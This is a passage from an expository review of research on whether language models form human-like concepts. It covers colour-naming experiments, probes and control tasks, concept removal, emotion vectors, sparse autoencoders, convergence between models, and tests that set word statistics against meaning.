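In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) used the original form of the information bottleneck. They tested 39 models on the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey, a study of colour words in 110 languages. Text-only models received each colour as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, while models that process images could also receive a patch of the colour. Each model had to choose one of 14 English colour words for each chip.

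Many models did surprisingly badly, given how much English they were trained on. Several smaller models and many without instruction tuning produced groupings with no clear pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers in both grouping and efficiency. A few models grouped colours coherently but differently from English speakers. The largest Olmo 2 model, for instance, produced a system resembling that of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey.

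That same Olmo 2 model may have learned a good deal about colours from text before it could use that knowledge to answer questions. In snapshots from its training, its agreement with English colour naming rose only slightly over up to 6 trillion tokens of text, then jumped within the first thousand steps of a later stage whose data included examples of following instructions. OLMo-7B matched human categories of objects early in training, but that test examined the model's internal numbers, while the colour test examined Olmo 2's answers.

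The format of the question mattered too. Showing colours as images did not help the larger models, and sometimes made their results worse. The four best models all did much worse when the researchers described colours in coordinates based on human vision, even though these should make similar colours easier to recognise. Web pages use red, green and blue values far more often, so the models seem to depend partly on a familiar notation.

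### Passing on invented words

A model that names colours like an English speaker might only be repeating English. To test whether models have a bias of their own, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment in which people learn an invented language and pass it on. In the human version, by Jing Xu and colleagues (2013), each participant saw some colours with made-up names and then named all 330 colours. Some of those answers were used to teach the next participant, and this continued for 13 generations. Each chain of participants began with random names, but over time the languages became more regular and came to resemble real ones.

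The method works because each learner sees only a few examples and must guess the rest. Groupings that learners find natural gradually replace the random ones. Under idealised conditions, the languages that emerge depend only on the learners' biases, not on the language the chain started with.

For the models, each lesson was a list of examples in a prompt, with six examples for every word in the language. Each example paired three numbers with a nonsense word such as "tovo" or "feglu". Imel and Zaslavsky called the numbers "features" in the prompt and never mentioned colour. They ran chains with four of the models that had done best at naming colours: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

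All four models moved from random names towards efficient systems that were more like human languages, and came near the theoretical limit after about four generations. But only Gemini ended up with systems as varied in complexity as human ones. The others moved towards simple systems that made few distinctions. In the hardest condition, with 14 words and 84 examples, most of them switched to simple systems immediately, perhaps because they could not keep track of so many examples.

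This difference matters more than closeness to the limit. A language with a single word for all colours lies exactly on the limit, because it has no complexity and no language that simple could be more accurate. A chain can therefore become efficient just by losing distinctions. Gemini's chains are better evidence of a useful bias, since they stayed efficient while keeping more words in use. Shifting Gemini's final systems around the colour wheel, so that the groups kept their shapes but covered different hues, reduced both their efficiency and their similarity to human languages. This test was less conclusive for the other three models.

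Two features of the experiment may have helped the models. Each prompt included the model's ten most recent answers, which the researchers added partly to make its naming more consistent. A model could also guess, without being told, that three numbers between 0 and 1 stand for a colour. Grouping similar numbers would produce tidy categories without any knowledge of colour, but Gemini's category systems were more efficient and more like human ones than those of a simple algorithm that learned from the numbers. In a small further test, Gemini learned invented names for 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Its categories again became more compact over the generations, though the researchers did not compare them with people's categories.

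Efficiency alone would not have shown that these systems were human-like. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) created 800 artificial colour vocabularies by choosing central colours at random and assigning other colours mainly to the nearest centre. All were highly efficient, and as a group they were more efficient than human vocabularies, but 38% were unlike any language in the World Color Survey. In the paper's simulations, small neural networks produced systems that were clearly both efficient and human-like only when they passed a language on and also used it to communicate with one another. Gemini needed only to pass the language on, perhaps because it had already learned from text written by people who communicate about colours.

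### Two standards of efficiency

The two studies define the information worth keeping differently, so the finding that models compress more than people doesn't directly contradict the finding that they compress like people. Imel and Zaslavsky judged human and artificial vocabularies by the same outside standard, how well a word preserves differences that human eyes can see. Shani and colleagues judged human categories by how well they preserve differences in a particular model's representations. In the mushroom example, this is like judging the words "safe" and "poisonous" by how well they convey colour.

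The subject matter also differed. Three numbers specify a colour completely, and scientists have mapped in great detail how people perceive colours. No comparable map exists for everything people know about birds or furniture, so the relevant information is much harder to define for the categories Rosch studied. It is still possible, and Imel and Zaslavsky cite earlier work in which people's names for household objects also came close to the theoretical limit. This counts against the idea that human categories are generally inefficient, and suggests that they look inefficient mainly when the standard comes from a model.

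## Looking for concepts inside the network

Distances between words can miss much of what a model has learned about a category. Researchers look for a particular concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the model's internal numbers.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's representations separate birds from other animals. The usual procedure has four steps:

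1. Collect sentences that each name an animal, and label each one "bird" or "not a bird".
2. Run the sentences through the model and record h, the list of numbers at one layer for the animal's name. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Train the probe, which multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability: P(bird) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels.
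4. Test the probe on animals that did not appear in training.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let w be (2, −1) and b be −1. If the model represents "robin" as (2, 1), the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives a probability of 0.88. If it represents "bat" as (1, 2), the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

If the probe does well on new animals, the representations contain information that separates birds from other animals, and a weighted sum can extract it. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible representations, along which the probe's score for "bird" rises. It is less clear how much of the work of separating birds from other animals the model had done before the probe was trained.

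### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that if a model's internal numbers preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy may then reflect its own training more than the model's.

Their solution was a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no connection with language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. They tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

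| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorise most of the random labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have made it easier for the probe to identify each word.

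*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a good reason not to treat the control as a realistic language task, but the control is still a useful measure of how much a probe can memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes selectivity as the way to check a probe.

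Testing the bird probe on unfamiliar species prevents it from succeeding by memorising that robins are birds, but it could still succeed because bird names tend to appear near "nest" and "feathers". Ruling this out requires a comparison with representations that contain only word statistics.

### Colours, cities and dates

In an early test using colour words, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips. They located each chip in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space based on human vision. They then put colour words into simple sentences and trained a linear probe to predict the chips' positions from the representations in three text-trained models, including BERT. As a control, they randomly swapped the chips' positions.

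Selectivity here is the share of the variation in colour that the probe could predict, minus the share it could predict in the control. It reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, a similar model. The models had therefore learned a good deal from text alone about how colours look. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, with its fixed word vectors, scored 0.72, and statistics of which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.70 to 0.72. When the researchers instead compared the distances between 18 common colour terms, BERT's best layer in those sentences had a rank correlation of 0.24 with human colour space, and FastText had 0.23. These differences are small, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that the large models capture the structure of colour markedly better.

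Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same kind of comparison to more famous results. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes on Llama 2 that could predict where places are and when historical figures died. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors. This table compares them on the places and people that all the methods covered:

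| Representation | Variation explained: latitude / longitude | Typical error (km) | Variation explained: year of death | Typical error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Fixed vectors can contain geography because people write differently about different places. The vectors for eastern place names, for example, were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. Much of Llama's advantage over the averaged words came from putting places in the right country. Guessing each place's latitude as the average for its country would explain 96% of the variation. When Barenholtz left a continent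 out of the probes' training data, none of them could locate it.

The Wikipedia vectors have an advantage in this comparison because each belongs to a known place or person, whereas Llama has to work out which one a name refers to. Even so, Llama's typical error for places was less than a third of theirs. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe cannot establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. This limitation matters less for human concepts, because a model that groups cities by country based on the words around their names has still learned a grouping that people use.

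### Removing a concept

Even if a concept is present, the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the information a probe found and checking whether the model's predictions change. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts the part of each representation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In the earlier example, this turns "robin" from (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6) and leaves "bat" at (1, 2). The probe now gives both words the same probability, 0.27. If the model continues sentences about robins as well as before, it was not relying on the removed direction. *Amnesic Probing* found that a probe's high accuracy on a property does not mean that the model uses that property to predict words.

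Removing a direction can also damage other information, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that an older removal method failed this check in two of three cases because random removals did more harm than removing the property. Two newer methods passed in all three cases, so conclusions based on the older method need some caution.

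Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested whether next-token prediction depends on a concept's directions while the model is still learning. In two small models at 19 points in training, they measured how sensitive the prediction error was to changes along the directions for 12 properties, including parts of speech and broad categories of noun. They then subtracted the sensitivity found with random labels. For 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other, this measure first peaked before the period when probes improved fastest. This suggests that learning to predict text helps to create these categories. However, most of the properties concerned grammar or word frequency, and even the noun categories were much broader than "bird".

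### Adding an emotion

Researchers can also strengthen a concept inside a model and observe the effect. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "desperate" and "proud", without naming the emotion. To compute a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

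The main dimension along which these vectors differed correlated with human ratings of valence (pleasantness) at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal (intensity) at 0.66. Both correlations cover the 45 emotions that had human ratings.

Valence has proved easier to reproduce than arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two open models. Arousal correlations reached at most 0.45 with stories written by one of the models and stayed below 0.21 with stories written by the other. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested a model that had no post-training and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. But the arousal result appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as a replication.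 GPT-4's direct ratings of words were also closer to people's on valence than on arousal.

Word statistics alone could explain the match on valence. Hollowell found much of the same structure in the fixed vectors at the model's input. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to sort similar stories among 12 emotions and got 41% to 51% right, compared with 8% for guessing. A story written without the word "desperate" is still full of other words that people use about desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues expected simple methods to find similar structure and treated that structure as a basic check on their vectors.

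Their other tests are harder to explain by word choice. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 strengthened the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although only one digit changed. The researchers also asked the model to choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and added emotion vectors while it read about some of them. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors therefore affect what the model does, which a probe alone could not have shown.

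*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that people's emotions do not have such uniform neural signatures. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude's emotional processes work like ours. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Claude has our concept of fear, because a person can have a stable concept of fear even if no two frightening experiences look the same in a brain scan.

### Guessing a word from its definition

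A probe usually tests one property at a time. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu and colleagues examined how a model organises well over a thousand everyday objects at once. They mainly used a version of Llama 3 70B trained only on next-token prediction, so post-training can't explain the results.

The model worked as a reverse dictionary. It saw example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to produce "moon". It gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24, and further examples helped little. The researchers took the model's internal numbers at the end of the description as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

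The model also did well with different descriptions of the same thing, and scrambling the word order made its answers worse, which suggests that it wasn't just copying definitions from its training text. In another test, one of the examples paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word.

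They then compared these representations with human judgements:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out, matching people's choices | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into human categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

On the odd-one-out test, the model scored a little over halfway between chance (33%) and the noise ceiling (67.7%). It did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. Part of the model's advantage over FastText comes from having a full description. Another older set of vectors, which has a separate vector for each sense of a word, scored 49.7%, much closer to the model's score.

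The representations also captured differences within categories. People had rated items on 52 combinations of category and feature, such as animals for speed and size, and clothing for age. The median correlation between the model-based estimates and people's ratings was 0.82. This is stronger evidence about structure within categories than the weak typicality results based on distances from a category's name, although features such as speed don't necessarily indicate how typical an animal is.

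Finally, the researchers used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. They fitted a linear formula to predict activity at each point in the brain from the model's representation of the object's description. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces, bodies and places. FastText explained little activity that the model did not. But in areas that process simpler visual information, a representation built from people's odd-one-out choices explained activity that the model's could not.

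A model trained on text can help predict how a brain responds to a photograph. But the fitted formula, much like a probe, shows only that the model's representations contain information related to the brain's activity. The brain may organise that information quite differently. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

All of these tests begin with something people already distinguish, such as a colour, an emotion or a kind of object. A positive result can show that the model represents the human concept, but it can't show that the concept is prominent among everything the model represents, or rule out thousands of other groupings that no person would think to test.

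### Categories without labels

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, found a way to give a probe much less guidance. Linguists sort names and similar phrases into types such as people, organisations, dates and quantities. The researchers told their probe only whether a phrase belonged to any of these types, but made it reach that decision through 32 unlabelled classes:

P(yes) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ·h))

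Each class i has its own weights wᵢ, and σ is the function from the bird example that turns a total into a probability. A phrase gets a high probability if it scores highly on at least one class. The training also rewarded the probe for using many classes and for assigning each phrase clearly to one. The labels didn't separate people from dates, so any such separation had to come from the model's representations.

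Some of the resulting categories were familiar. ELMo had a clear class for people, and BERT had one for dates. Others differed from the linguists' categories. BERT grouped people with countries and nationalities. Linguists separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with ordinals and put larger numbers elsewhere. This may be because small numbers are far more common in text. The models also split some grammatical roles, such as the performer of an action, into much finer types than the linguists did.

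A conventional probe would have missed these differences. A probe given all the linguists' labels recovered their types from BERT with a score of 0.87 out of 1, compared with about 0.50 without the labels. The linguists' distinctions were available in BERT's representations, but many were not prominent. As Michael and colleagues point out, the method can also miss categories that are there, so its failure to find a class for laws or languages does not show that BERT had none.

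In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) looked at distinctions that people find difficult. For each of three distinctions, they took 100 sentences on each side and divided the average distance between the two groups by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Distinction | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
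| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

They suggest that models separate concepts less well when people find the boundary less clear. The hate speech result fits this pattern, since trained annotators often disagree about which messages count as hate speech. But BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare, which does not fit the pattern.

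Subject matter could explain the results just as well. The academic topics have different vocabularies, whereas all the tweets were about the 2020 American presidential election. Averaging the representations of all the words in a tweet probably preserves its topic better than its attitude. A probe trained on labeled tweets might still find a direction for hatefulness, and a model could represent it clearly at the point where it has to respond. A more direct test would check whether the tweets annotators disagree about lie near the model's boundary between hateful and non-hateful tweets.

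### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the method that found the "toxic persona" feature in misaligned models, dispense with human labels during training. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the first network's representations by way of an intermediate list of features:

f = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Df + c

The first line turns the model's representation h into a much longer list of features f. E is a table of weights, a is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line uses another table, D, and more constants, c, to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original representation. In a common version, training minimises

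|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σf

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder has to describe each representation with only a few of them. A feature might then be zero for nearly all text and high only in passages about, say, legal disputes.

To name a feature, a researcher collects the passages where it is most active and looks for what they have in common. A short description often fits, because people wrote the text, and mostly about things they have words for. This makes it possible to name many features.

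The features still depend on how many the autoencoder is allowed. Suppose, ignoring other words and the constants, that a model represents "robin" as (3, 1) and "owl" as (3, −1). An autoencoder with one feature does best with the direction (1, 0), which is active at 3 for both words and leaves a squared error of 1 for each. A researcher would call this feature "bird". An autoencoder with two features can give each word its own direction and reconstruct both exactly. Each feature is active at √10, or about 3.16, so the penalty hardly rises. The autoencoder no longer has a "bird" feature, although the model hasn't changed.

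The set of features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A popular design that keeps a fixed number of the most active features was less consistent than one trained with a penalty on feature activity. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

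The 30% figure overstates the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the recurring features account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The other features contribute little individually, and many respond to rare details of wording. They still tend to fall within the same region of the model's activity each time, but each autoencoder divides that region differently. This is the practical version of a problem with the identifiability theorems, which allow a model to store the sum and difference of two concepts instead of the concepts themselves.

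Naming the features adds another layer of human choice. A label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, and even the strongest can be misleading. At least 52% of Hollowell's emotion vectors, which came from averages rather than an autoencoder, were most active on tokens with no conceptual content. People are also likely to notice features that match a word they know and dismiss the rest as noise, so human judgment shapes the final list of "concepts" even though the method starts without human labels.

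Researchers increasingly use another language model to name the concepts, which makes it harder to tell whose concepts the labels reflect. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that a model represents a concept as the region where several attributes overlap, so that a bird might be whatever has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. That definition would exclude penguins, which people count as birds. To test the proposal, Xiong took categories from WordNet, a human-compiled database similar to a dictionary, but used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and label which things have them. If a model reproduces those attributes, it matches GPT-4o's judgments, which is only indirect evidence that it matches people's.

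Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that recovered features fall well short of human concepts, which people can combine systematically and which are stable from one person to the next. Shani would rather build explicit concepts into models, but acknowledges that someone would have to decide whose concepts to use. The criticism is fair for individual features, since many change from one autoencoder to the next. It is less convincing for the model as a whole, because a model might have a stable concept of a bird that the autoencoder divides arbitrarily.

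### Convergence between models

A grouping is less likely to be an accident of one network if other networks share it. Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that models that did well at the reverse-dictionary task organised objects similarly, while those that did badly differed from one another. The more closely a model's structure matched that of Llama 3 70B, the better it did on other tests of language and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Xu and colleagues connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

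Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence was misleading. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and they rise as models use longer lists of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 offer 2,304. Larger models can therefore seem more alike than smaller ones by chance.

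To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, so that its "robin" might be compared with the other's "horse", and recalculated the scores many times. They counted only similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Items still had similar nearest neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Chance has much less effect on the overlap between neighbours. If each item has 10 neighbours among 1,000 others, two unrelated models should share about 1% of them.

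*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for choosing the best layers may have removed the trend, so whether the overall geometry converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The agreement about neighbours is better established. Two models might therefore both place the robin next to the sparrow but disagree about how birds as a group relate to mammals.

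Even complete agreement between models would not show that they agree with people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For text-trained models, those observations are what people write, so two models could share the same reporting bias and agree that bananas are usually green. Models also share training methods and much of their training text, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The better models tend to share Llama 3 70B's structure, yet on the odd-one-out task it scored 15 points below the human ceiling and was weakest on colour.

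Agreement with people therefore needs its own tests. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention the match with brains only briefly, and treats it as a separate prediction. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that, in four model families, bigger and better models organise concepts more like WikiData and similar databases of human knowledge. This is more direct evidence of convergence with something people made. But these databases record how things are related, not how typical or salient they are, so a model could match one exactly and still differ from people on both.

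## Experiments that set word statistics against meaning

In ordinary text, the correct answer to a question is usually also a common one. "Robins are birds" is both true and common, so a model could produce it by applying a concept or by repeating familiar wording. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment got through small talk by repeating familiar wording. To tell these explanations apart, researchers construct cases in which the likely answer is wrong and see which answer the model gives.

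### Decoding unlikely sentences

*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 with rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding a message requires no knowledge of what people tend to write, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own" instead of "owl".

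Bayes' rule helps to explain this error:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) · P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of writing. Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". If a decoder confuses the two codes once in 10,000 times, the odds still favour "owl" by about 10 to 1, but if it confuses them once in 100 times, they favour "own" by about 10 to 1. GPT-4 could therefore make its error without ignoring the cipher. It applied the cipher unreliably, and the less reliable the decoding, the more the answer depends on what people usually write. With a rarer cipher, rot-10, some of its answers had almost nothing to do with the message, including one that was the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

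How often people write about a task also affected GPT-4's performance. It sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so sorting backwards was not the problem in itself.

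Later methods improved these results. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero on most letter shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out its steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

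These percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are far more capable. But probability can still affect a model with near-perfect accuracy. When o1-preview made acronyms from the first or second letters of words, it was right at least 99.9% of the time in both cases, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version, which is rarer.

Probability also influences people. *Embers of Autoregression* cites an experiment in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. The paper predicts that people decoding the sentence about the owl would probably write "own" too, but would be better than GPT-4 at ignoring probability when a task has a fixed rule. Its experiments tested only models, so they show that probability influenced the models, but not that the models differed from people. Showing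 a difference requires testing people and models on the same items.

### Defining a concept and using it

Models can also find definitions ready-made in text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts, which they defined correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the percentage of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The rate was high for every model and in every subject area.

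Defining a concept correctly but failing to classify new examples of it is the reverse of the usual human pattern, in which people recognise games and horses that they would struggle to define. A model could repeat a textbook definition without having the concept, because those words are likely to appear together in text, but the new example it has to classify may be one that nobody has written about.

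Some of these failures could have other causes. A model might correctly explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then write a middle line with eight because it counts syllables badly, even though it has the concept of a haiku. Failing to classify examples is better evidence of a gap in the concept, if classifying them doesn't require a similar skill. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current ones.

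### Invented languages

The best evidence that models can follow meaning against familiar patterns comes from languages that nobody uses. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to models in English, without sample output, to test the view that surface patterns, such as which words occur together, explain everything a model does. They ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without post-training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. To check whether the models could have memorised the answers, they searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages.

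One set of tasks checked whether models merely repeat what they have just read. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. This table shows the median percentage of letter pairs in each story that came from the list:

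| Model | Ordinary story | List shown, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

Seeing the list had a small effect, while being told to use it had a very large one. Llama hardly used the pairs even when told to. The results for the other models rule out simple echoing, but they do not show that the models told a story in the new language, because a model could score highly by stringing the listed pairs together at random.

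Another task asked models to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In English, verbs that appear close together usually have related meanings. When the researchers also asked for the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, every model chose less similar verbs. This is closer to a test of concepts, because the model has to identify related verbs and avoid them. But the researchers measured similarity with cosines and did not ask people whether the verbs seemed unrelated.

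The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. In one pair, the verb endings worked like this:

| Tense | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copied "-qw" from the first language into the second would turn a past event into a future one. A correct translation had to follow about 15 such rules at once, including rules about word order and family relationships. All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were.

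A second translation task had about 17 rules, and its answers consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation, with no characters from the prompt. Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 means an answer contains the same short sequences of characters as the correct one, in the same proportions. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

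It is very hard to explain Qwen's exact answers by which words usually occur together. The answers suggest that it could apply ideas such as past tense and possession in a form it had probably never seen, which is part of having a concept. GPT-4o's score fell, which suggests that the model still depended heavily on familiar symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can form some abstractions based on meaning, not that they understand language as people do. The prompts also stated every rule, whereas a model learning from ordinary text has to work out what counts as a bird from scattered uses of the word.

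### Patterns with and without a rule

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, gave people and neural networks the same game. The player saw a grid of 49 tiles, all covered except one red tile, and had to find the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical shape.

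For each rule, the researchers made a second set of boards that had similar statistics but did not follow the rule:

1. They trained a separate network to predict the colour of one hidden tile from all the others, using boards that followed the rule.
2. They started with a random board and recoloured each tile in turn, using the probabilities that this network gave.
3. They went over the whole board 20 times.

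The new boards closely matched the originals in how many tiles were red and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour. A player who relied only on these statistics should do about equally well on both sets, while a player who recognised the rule should do better on the originals.

People did better on the boards that followed a rule, while the networks did slightly better on the matched boards. On one symmetrical board, a network tended to pick a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people picked one that had to be red. Some networks did better on the matched boards even though they had been trained only on boards with a rule. The overall pattern was the same in four kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind most language models.

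However, the main network did better with the rule when the shape was a rectangle or a cross, and people gained no clear advantage from symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also note that people already knew what a rectangle was, and that another neural network had generated the matched boards, which may have made those boards easier for networks to learn.

This experiment is better evidence than the cipher that networks differ from people, because people played the same boards. But its networks learned only from the game, not from text. A language model has read a great deal about rectangles and symmetry, so it may have some of the prior knowledge that helped people. The results show that a network can perform well on examples of a rule by learning their statistics, but they don't show that a language model must do the same.

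### Training a model to predict synonyms

Researchers can also change what a model learns to predict. In next-token prediction, only the word that the writer used counts as correct. If a sentence reads "this sticker can be placed here", training lowers the probability of "put", although "put" would mean the same thing. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, instead rewarded a model for the total probability it gave to a set of synonyms:

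loss = −log Σ p(t | sentence so far)

The sum covers every word t in the set. If a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "put" 0.3 and "attached" 0.1, the ordinary loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the new loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. Moving probability from "put" to "placed" would reduce the ordinary loss but leave the new one unchanged.

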